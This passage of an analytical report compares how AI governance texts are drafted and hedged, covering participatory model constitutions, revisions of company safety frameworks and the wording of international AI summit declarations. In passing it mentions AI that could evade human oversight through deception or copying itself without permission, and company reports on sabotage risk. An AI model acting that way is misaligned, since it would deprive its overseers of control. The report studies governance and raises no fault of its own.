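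The survey responses were more like an outside expert's comments on an IPCC report than a government's. The 1,000 participants could reveal an unclear sentence or an unpopular rule, but without a veto they had nothing to bargain with. We therefore wouldn't expect them to push the writers towards vague compromises, and the survey doesn't show that they did.

### Living constitutions

Beltoft and colleagues would give the public more formal power. Their proposal, for what they call a living constitution, is aimed at countries that build their own AI models, with Denmark as the main example. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and model developers would decide. The committee would give each provision one of three labels:

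- A provision is "settled" if the committee agrees on it without serious objections. Most of the text should fall into this group.
- It is "contested" if a lasting disagreement about values calls for a minority version beside the main one.
- It is "underdetermined" if the committee deliberately leaves the question open, for example because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

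Under other drafting procedures, readers often can't tell whether a group wrote "appropriate" because its members disagreed, wanted to leave room for discretion, or wrote carelessly. A "contested" or "underdetermined" label would show them the reason. The same committee would write both versions of a contested provision, because a separate body might draft the minority's version badly.

Beltoft and colleagues recognise that too many contested provisions could make the whole document unclear. They try to limit this by requiring whoever requests the label to prove that the disagreement meets the criteria. Nobody has yet trained a model on such a text to see how it handles two versions of a rule. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could describe both positions, use the main one by default, or leave the decision to a person.

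They did simulate whether hostile citizens could take over the process. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens. Citizens submit 20 new provisions in each of 100 rounds. An honest committee member has an 85% chance of correctly judging whether a provision is harmful, while a hostile member has a 95% chance of voting for a harmful one. A provision passes with 25 votes.

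Beltoft and colleagues counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the provisions in the resulting text were harmless. When hostile citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% of citizens hostile. When they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the same success rate held with up to 80% hostile.

Some simple arithmetic shows where this resilience comes from. If h committee members are hostile, the expected number of votes for a harmful provision is:

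0.15 × (50 − h) + 0.95 × h = 7.5 + 0.8h

A typical harmful provision gets the 25 votes it needs to pass when about 22 members are hostile. The simulation assumes that all 25 developers are honest, so those 22 would have to be among the committee's 25 citizens. Failures start earlier because some random draws put unusually many hostile citizens on the committee, and some votes go badly by chance. If developers held 38 seats, a typical harmful provision would fail even with 12 hostile citizens.

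The results match this. When at least 75% of citizens were hostile, the typical text was entirely harmless if developers held three-quarters of the seats, but almost entirely harmful if they held a quarter. So the simulation mostly shows that a committee is safe from hostile citizens when enough of its members are honest developers. People who worry mainly about the developers can't take reassurance from it. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats would also remove much of the power the proposal gives citizens.

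The simulation is more informative about delay. Even with no hostile citizens, the committee ended with an average of 465 items waiting, and only 77% of the harmless proposals made it into the text. New provisions alone filled the committee's capacity of 20 items a round, so every claim of disagreement added to the queue. A larger capacity would help, but a real participatory process would still have to trade off the number of suggestions it reviews against the attention it gives each one.

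### Who should have a say?

Many people object to small groups of authors for reasons unrelated to clarity. Frazier, for example, complains that the people Claude affects gave its designers no mandate. Beltoft and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in a free and reasoned discussion. On this view, writing a text carefully and well isn't enough to make it legitimate.

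Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, responded in the Yale talk that elected governments are a better source of democratic input than focus groups. OpenAI's survey supports his argument, because a company that runs a consultation chooses the participants and the questions, and can reject the answers. Voters can remove a government, and a government can pass laws that a company has to obey.

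Beltoft and colleagues concede that their own proposal faces a related problem, because whoever designs a participatory process has to decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participants have authorised those decisions. An elected parliament doesn't avoid this problem entirely, but it starts with a mandate.

Still, the argument is stronger as a criticism of focus groups than as a defense of what companies do now. Until a government acts, a few employees still decide. Elected governments represent only their own citizens, while people all over the world use Claude. Legislators are also unlikely to spend time on details such as whether a chatbot should praise a bad poem.

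Governments and surveys may therefore suit different parts of a model specification. A survey seems good enough for questions of tone, where the stakes are low and users can change the default. Carlsmith's argument is strongest for rules users can't override, because people subject to those rules have no other way to change them.

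## How do company approval and outside negotiation shape safety frameworks?

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced fairly simple limits with promises that depend more on their own judgment or on what rivals do. The European Union instead had 13 independent experts write a code of practice for such companies, and about 1,000 participants could comment on it. The code is backed by a law.

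Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 company frameworks. Readers can use it to check what a framework covers but not how strong it is, because it doesn't score them.

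### Who writes and who approves

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but the policy gives it no veto over changes to the policy.

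Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names no authors, but Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he pushed for the 2026 rewrite for about a year and led the work on it. He had also worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He seems to have been close to a lead drafter, although Anthropic doesn't disclose how many colleagues commented or what changes the board asked for.

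Google DeepMind's process is less visible. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) signed the announcement of the third version of its framework, but they didn't necessarily write the framework itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". The Bletchley Declaration contains almost the same phrase, so a company can use diplomatic wording without needing diplomats to agree to it. The April 2026 revision added a section on governance, which a critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls thin. The reviewer's main complaint is that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

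OpenAI's main safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework*. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and has sections on input from outside experts, who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company updates and approves the document. Even when a company has a formal approval process, outsiders may still be unable to tell who proposed a particular sentence or who objected to it.

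### Anthropic's promise to pause

In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated this in May. The promise was firm and ambitious but not very precise, because Anthropic decided what level of risk was acceptable.

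It also had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, trace how the promise and the exception changed together:

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if the required safeguards weren't ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
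| 2.0, October 2024 | The same, in the words quoted above | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards | In all other situations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same | The same, but the text adds that Anthropic remains free to pause |

The second version's exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Counting hedges only in the main sentence would also have missed the exception.

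Williams and Freund point out that the 2026 rewrite reversed the policy's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. Both versions depend on rivals, but when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, its default is now to continue rather than hold back.

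Anthropic's official reason is that one company can't control the risk from the whole industry. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Karnofsky also thinks a company has an incentive not to admit reaching a threshold that would trigger a pause.

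Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were worried at first but became more positive, because they thought the new risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals would make the company more transparent. Losing the promise to pause troubled them less than it did others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. This is a fair defence of the new text, but it implies that the old one had looked more ambitious than it was.

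The latest version, from July 2026, separates kinds of promise that the old policy had mixed together:

| Part of the policy | How firm is it? | How clear is it? | How much does it demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Firm | Fairly clear, because the protections already exist | Little beyond current practice |
| Meet the goals in a public roadmap | Explicitly "not hard commitments" | Often clear, with target dates | A moderate amount |
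| Delay development when Anthropic is ahead | Firm once the conditions are met | Vague about the conditions | A lot, but rarely |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone | Vague about what counts as a "strong argument" for safety | The most |

Anthropic's promise to delay applies if the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it lasts until the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the promise applies, but the word count described earlier can miss this vagueness because the promise contains none of the seven core vague words from the treaty study.

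In its roadmap, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the company said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Readers can check the result, but we can't tell whether the company would have done the work anyway.

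*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. In its July policy, Anthropic had already said that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment required it. The pause covers only general release, whereas the old promise covered both training and deployment. Still, the pause is a reason not to predict a company's behaviour from the weakest sentence in its policy.

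### What happened to the precise rules

Precise rules are easier to break, and Anthropic's early policy had several. One required tests at least every three months. In 2024 the company found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It admitted this, along with other lapses it considered minor, and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that rushed tests had been of lower quality, and lists the need for more flexible policies among its lessons.

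The same revision also removed Anthropic's promises to spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its full abilities during testing, and to leave a sixfold safety margin before the next danger threshold. Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort that an attacker might make, and with informal estimates of future progress. It explained that specific methods go out of date. This could easily be true, but the change also left outsiders with fewer numbers to check.

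According to Karnofsky, even Anthropic's employees disagreed about whether the company's security standard for its more capable models was meant to stop a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model. In May 2025, the month it put the standard into effect, Anthropic changed a footnote to say that the standard didn't require protection against any sophisticated insiders. The new wording was clearer and less demanding. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't call for that protection.

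Anthropic dropped a threshold on automated research when its models were close to reaching it. The old policy required the company to develop a full argument that it had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this point, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and needed more subjective judgment than it liked. The rewrite two weeks later removed both the threshold and this requirement. The timing doesn't show that Opus 4.6 caused the rewrite, since Karnofsky had wanted one for about a year. Anthropic had also started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, which covered some of what the old policy required.

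The remaining threshold became more precise. In February it referred to AI that could "compress" two years of progress into one. Readers with no power to block the text pointed out an accidental ambiguity, since this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic responded in April by confirming that it meant the pace. The July version gives an example in which compute and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year, so double the pace means 9 × 9, or 81 times.

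In August 2026 Anthropic reported that early indicators suggested its progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, so a precise and accurate phrase can still leave out what readers most need to know.

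In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". Even this narrow disagreement would have been hard to have if the threshold had been vaguer.

Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the work had been redacted. Anthropic therefore had a large say in how well readers could check METR's conclusions, though it couldn't choose them.

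### OpenAI's limit on release

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and graded the risks of its models on a scale that included "medium", "high" and "critical". The company would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards. According to a LessWrong comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI would also continue to develop a model only if the remaining risk was high or lower.

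The second version, in April 2025, replaced the limit on risk with a requirement for safeguards. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, before release, models with "high" capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models with "critical" capability also need them during development.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| To release a model | Remaining risk must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a high-capability model |
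| To continue developing it | Remaining risk must be high or lower | Safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a critical-capability model |

Somebody at OpenAI had to judge whether a risk was medium under the old rule, but the rule at least named a point on a scale, which the word "sufficiently" doesn't. The company nevertheless presented the change as strengthening the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient, and argues that safety will depend more on real-world safeguards as models become more capable.

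The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it also found that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked. A rewrite can therefore make a framework easier to understand while making its central promise vaguer and so harder to break.

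Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had also added a provision under which it would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic had given itself an exception for rivals' behaviour six months earlier. Neither company needed the other's consent to its text, but each wrote with the other's possible behaviour in mind, which makes a framework approved by one company less independent than it looks.

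The wording started to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The 2023 rule would have let OpenAI continue development only if its safeguards brought the risk down to high or lower. The 2025 rule requires the safeguards to be sufficient. A strict reader might reach the same answer under both rules, but the 2025 rule leaves more room for a lenient reading.

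### What legal exposure may do to the wording

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now require frameworks on catastrophic risk, which companies used to write voluntarily. The companies' own texts helped to shape these laws. If a regulator can hold a company to whatever it publishes, the company's lawyers have a reason to weaken any promise that goes further than the law.

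The clearest evidence so far is about which documents companies put their promises in. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and explains in a footnote to its main policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, not as defined in any statute. OpenAI (2026) similarly published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its other practices, including those that go beyond current law.

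The companies may have done this to keep their more ambitious promises away from regulators, but that is an inference. Anthropic says it wanted its main policy to stay focused and not cover every obligation. Both explanations could be true. One way to test them would be to compare the verbs in duties that appear in both of a company's documents. If legal exposure makes drafters cautious, "we will" in the voluntary text should become something weaker in the legal one.

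Legal duties can also add subjects to a framework. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. It argued that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that its terms of service and monitoring could deal with political misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. But the company's 2026 legal document has a section on "harmful manipulation", probably because the European code treats it as a risk to assess. Outside rules therefore seem to have restored much of the subject, although the two terms don't cover exactly the same thing.

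Anthropic's sale of shares in late 2026 gives a more direct view of legal caution. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph about whether the company would notice if AI sped up its research:

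- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On November 10, it disclosed that it had met its automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

Within one week, the text went from describing a possible danger to admitting it as fact. Fear of misleading investors is a plausible reason, but the filings don't show who asked for the changes. METR had published its reviews on November 5, and the company may have changed its mind. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors seem to have learned of it first through a legally required document.

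In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw the opposite tendency in the October filing. He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and made the company sound as normal as possible. Legal exposure could produce both results, since a company must disclose risks but also wants people to buy its shares.

The November decision also exposed a gap in the policy's wording. The promise to delay development applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But a day after judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, the company declared that its overall progress had. This left it unclear whether the promise depends on the company's progress or on a particular model. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". For the promise to take effect,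 the company would also need clear evidence that no rival was close.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the chapter requires companies to test and evaluate these models.

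The drafting of the EU's code of practice was much more open than the drafting at any of the three companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that 13 independent experts developed the code and more than 1,000 others contributed, including AI companies, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups and presented each draft in their own names.

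According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on July 10, 2025. For the third draft, participants had until March 30 to send written comments through a survey. Only participants and observers could use the survey, but anyone could read the draft, and the chairs set up a website with explanations for people who hadn't followed the earlier rounds.

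This resembles the one-text procedure that mediators use. Commenters couldn't block a sentence they disliked, so the experts had less reason to use vague wording to win anyone's consent. But the code is voluntary, so a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign. The experts also needed the Commission and the EU's member states to accept the code.

*European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the process was supposed to finish in May. The final text came 102 days after the deadline for comments on the third draft, with no public draft in between. A word-by-word comparison of the March and July versions would therefore combine the effects of the survey, any later meetings and the experts' own second thoughts. The first two revisions are better evidence about review, because less could happen unseen between drafts. Even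 in those revisions, a change that matches a company's request might also match someone else's.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign the code must show in other ways that they obey the AI Act, and may face closer scrutiny. In the earlier bargaining model, these consequences can lead a company to accept a stricter code. When the alternative is no promise, a company whose ideal strength is 2 accepts a code of up to 4. Suppose the law instead imposes duties of strength 5 on any company that doesn't sign. That alternative is 3 points from the company's ideal, so the company will accept a code of up to 5. Closer scrutiny of companies that refuse would raise the limit further.

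The 13 experts therefore had more room to write a demanding text than they would have had without a law behind them. But how demanding the code can be depends on what companies expect the law to require, and the AI Act's own duties are too general to make that clear. A company that expects lenient enforcement also has less reason to accept a strict code. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

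### How the two routes compare

In the European route, a company's main hedge is that it can decline to sign. The safety chapter itself lays down duties. Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic and needs no signature, so the company hedges within the document by sorting its statements into commitments, goals and recommendations. A count of words such as "may" in the two documents would partly reflect this difference in design.

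Neither company approval nor outside negotiation clearly produces vaguer text. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the phrases "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize" without needing any outsider's agreement, although one might expect vague phrases like "where appropriate" to be more common in a text with 1,000 commenters. Their vagueness fits the theory about lone authors better than the theory about compromise. Both companies say they can't yet specify the right safeguards for future models, and both also benefit from keeping their options open. Outsiders can't tell from the text which of these motives led to the vague wording.

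The routes differ most in ambition. Anthropic weakened its promise mainly because rivals might not make the same one. A common code largely removes that objection among the companies it covers, since each can expect the others to face similar duties, but it doesn't cover developers who stay out of the European market. The companies seem to accept the case for common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation as well as describing Anthropic's voluntary measures.

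A company's framework is also much easier to change. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and five more between late February and early July of 2026. Some of those changes closed gaps within weeks of a reader noticing them, which would be hard for a process with 1,000 participants. But the same board could approve the removal of the pause commitment. Anthropic's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for several small updates but not for the 2024 and 2026 rewrites, which changed the policy most, so readers have to compare those versions themselves.

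## What do governments gain and give up to agree on an AI declaration?

A company can put whatever it likes in its own safety framework, but a government that wants other countries to sign a declaration has to write something they will accept. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of signatories rose from 29 to 92 over four AI summits, and warnings about severe risks disappeared from the texts. The hosts may have dropped the warnings partly to get more signatures, but the agenda and the American government also changed over the same period. Two texts from a single summit are also evidence against that explanation, because the one with more signatories was more specific about severe risks.

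### Five texts from four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. The next summit produced a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) reproduces both. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 60 signatories, and the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92.

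| Text | Signatories | Who led the drafting | Timing | Strongest commitment | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Britain | A draft was circulating at least 13 days before adoption | Support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Probably the co-chairs, South Korea and Britain | Unknown | Support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes | Only a "broad range of risks" |
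| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Probably the same co-chairs | Unknown | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with the aim of having proposals before the next summit | Chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | France | EU governments discussed drafts in the three weeks before the final text | "Keep addressing" AI's risks to the reliability of information | None |
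| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | India | The wording was almost final nine days before the official date | Keep cooperating on "shared aspirations" | None |

Leaked drafts show some of how the declaration's wording changed before the Bletchley summit. Fortune (2023) reported on October 19 that Britain had sent attendees a draft, and according to Gulf News' *UK pushes to label AI as capable of 'catastrophic harm'*, officials hoped to settle the wording by October 25. The draft warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from AI's most dangerous capabilities. The final text replaced "significant" with "serious", which is slightly stronger if anything, but weakened the description of the capabilities from most dangerous to "most significant".

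A bigger change concerned AI that escapes control. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023), the draft warned that AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". The final declaration refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This covers much the same worry, but readers unfamiliar with that worry could easily miss it. The reports don't identify who asked for the change. The final text still kept the word "catastrophic", and China, the United States and Saudi Arabia all accepted it.

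The Paris statement changed very little in the last days before the summit. EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate on December 2, 2024, and discussed drafts on January 14, 21 and 31, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated January 30 that is nearly identical to the final text. The main oddity is a sentence about global governance. In the version the Council circulated on February 7, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments were working "towards a mapping" of the field, while in both the January draft and the final text they only took note of existing discussions. Either somebody reversed an edit or two versions were circulating at once.

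In New Delhi, India held the declaration back for a day after the summit. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) that more than 70 countries and organisations had signed and India hoped to pass 80. India doesn't seem to have given up any wording during the delay. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated February 10, differs from the published text only in small corrections and the blanks left for signatories.

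*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, describes earlier concessions. Negotiators changed the name of a proposed shared collection of tools and tests from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons". The declaration also leaves out "inclusivity", although it was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. The EU reportedly endorsed the declaration but not some of the attached projects, because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

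The published New Delhi text uses "voluntary" ten times and "take note" six times. Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The text never uses "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had called deepening their understanding of potential risks "especially urgent", but in New Delhi they said only that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" "remains important". The phrases are similar enough that the drafters may have started from the Bletchley wording and weakened it.

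### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain had organised the first summit, so its refusal to sign in Paris was a surprise. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson agreed with much of the statement but complained that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

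The United States declined to explain its decision, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance gave some idea of the reasons in a speech that warned too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes reported American objections to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

The two governments therefore seem to have objected to different things. If so, France might have persuaded both to sign by cutting the language about diversity and adding a section on national security. But many of the countries that signed may have cared about the passages the United States objected to, and any of them could have refused to sign a different text.

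RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a *Times* story that American officials had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The Paris statement doesn't mention existential risk, but it refers to the UN several times and covers AI's effect on the environment. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed, mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency. That fits the reported conditions quite well, but it doesn't prove that India removed those subjects at Washington's request.

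Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement in 2025 is harder to reconcile with its decision to sign in New Delhi, where the text is even less clear about global governance and contains nothing substantial about national security. Downing Street denied in 2025 that it was following the Trump administration and said the decision was based on Britain's own interests. Its priorities may have changed within a year, but even in 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it difficult to identify what in the Paris statement the government disagreed with.

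A government can refuse to sign a declaration without blocking it. France published its statement without the United States or the United Kingdom. This fits Underdal's later version of the law of the least ambitious program, which covers only parties an agreement can't do without. A host has to decide how much a missing signature matters, and India seems to have cared more than France about getting everyone to sign.

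### Did more signatures mean weaker words?

The two texts with the most signatories are the only two that don't mention severe risks. But later texts generally had more signatories, so another change after 2024 could explain the pattern.

A lot changed between the summits. France widened the agenda on purpose. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the organisation of the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". According to a commentary on eTrade for all, France's choice of the word "statement" instead of "declaration" reflected a deliberate reduction in ambition. India then organised its summit around economic and social benefits. Only one of its seven working groups was devoted to trusted AI, while others covered subjects such as human capital, science and social good (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The United States also had a new president by the time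 of the Paris summit.

The two Seoul texts make a better comparison, because the same hosts produced them on consecutive days. The ministers' statement had 28 signatories and the leaders' declaration had 11, yet the statement was much more specific about severe risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more signatories meant weaker wording. It described AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could escape oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. The leaders' declaration has nothing comparable. However, leaders may have left the technical details to their ministers, and China had endorsed neither text, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

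The membership lists also give reason to doubt that the New Delhi declaration lacks Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm simply because more countries signed it. Of the 28 countries that accepted the warning at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye later signed the New Delhi declaration. Newcomers might have blocked a similar warning in 2026, but most of the original group had accepted one before, so it seems at least as likely that some of them, including the United States, no longer wanted it.

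India's declaration could also have attracted 92 signatures because it was weak, rather than being weak because 92 parties negotiated it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, made this argument in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Kak thought the wide endorsement, especially by a country that had held out in Paris, showed that the agenda suited the AI industry.

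One reluctant member can limit what even a small group agrees to. In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, were negotiating a joint text on technology. French officials said the United States wouldn't commit to tackling the industry's environmental impact (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*).

Counting vague words gives a very different ranking of the summit texts. These are the results for the seven core words from the treaty study, such as "appropriate" and "necessary", over the whole of each text:

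| Text | Sentences with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Seoul ministers | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| New Delhi | 3 of 29 | 10% |
| Paris | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Seoul leaders, without the annex | 0 of 15 | 0% |

By this measure Bletchley is by far the vaguest, mostly because governments kept attaching "as appropriate" to things they might do. In Paris they promised so little that there was little to qualify. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the Paris draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". A word count can't detect that problem, so the falling scores after Bletchley shouldn't be treated as progress.

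### When experts write the first draft

Leaving the drafting to experts doesn't necessarily keep a text firm. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from industry, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019, and one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately criticised them in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*.

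Metzinger and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair first asked whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. Three of the items disappeared, and the published guidelines discuss the others as "critical concerns".

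Relabelling a prohibition as a concern makes it less binding, but its subject stays just as clear. The guidelines no longer rule out scoring citizens, for example, though readers still know what the term means.

This account comes from one participant, Metzinger, who had a stake in the deleted passages but still called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Two months later, the group went further in its policy recommendations, calling for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The dispute may therefore have been partly about which document should contain prohibitions.

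The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also started with experts. A group of more than 50 helped prepare its AI principles, which 42 governments adopted in May 2019. The principles are broad. Under one, AI systems should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, which leaves each government to decide what those words mean. This seems to be what the bargaining model would predict when governments agree on a general aim but expect to regulate differently.

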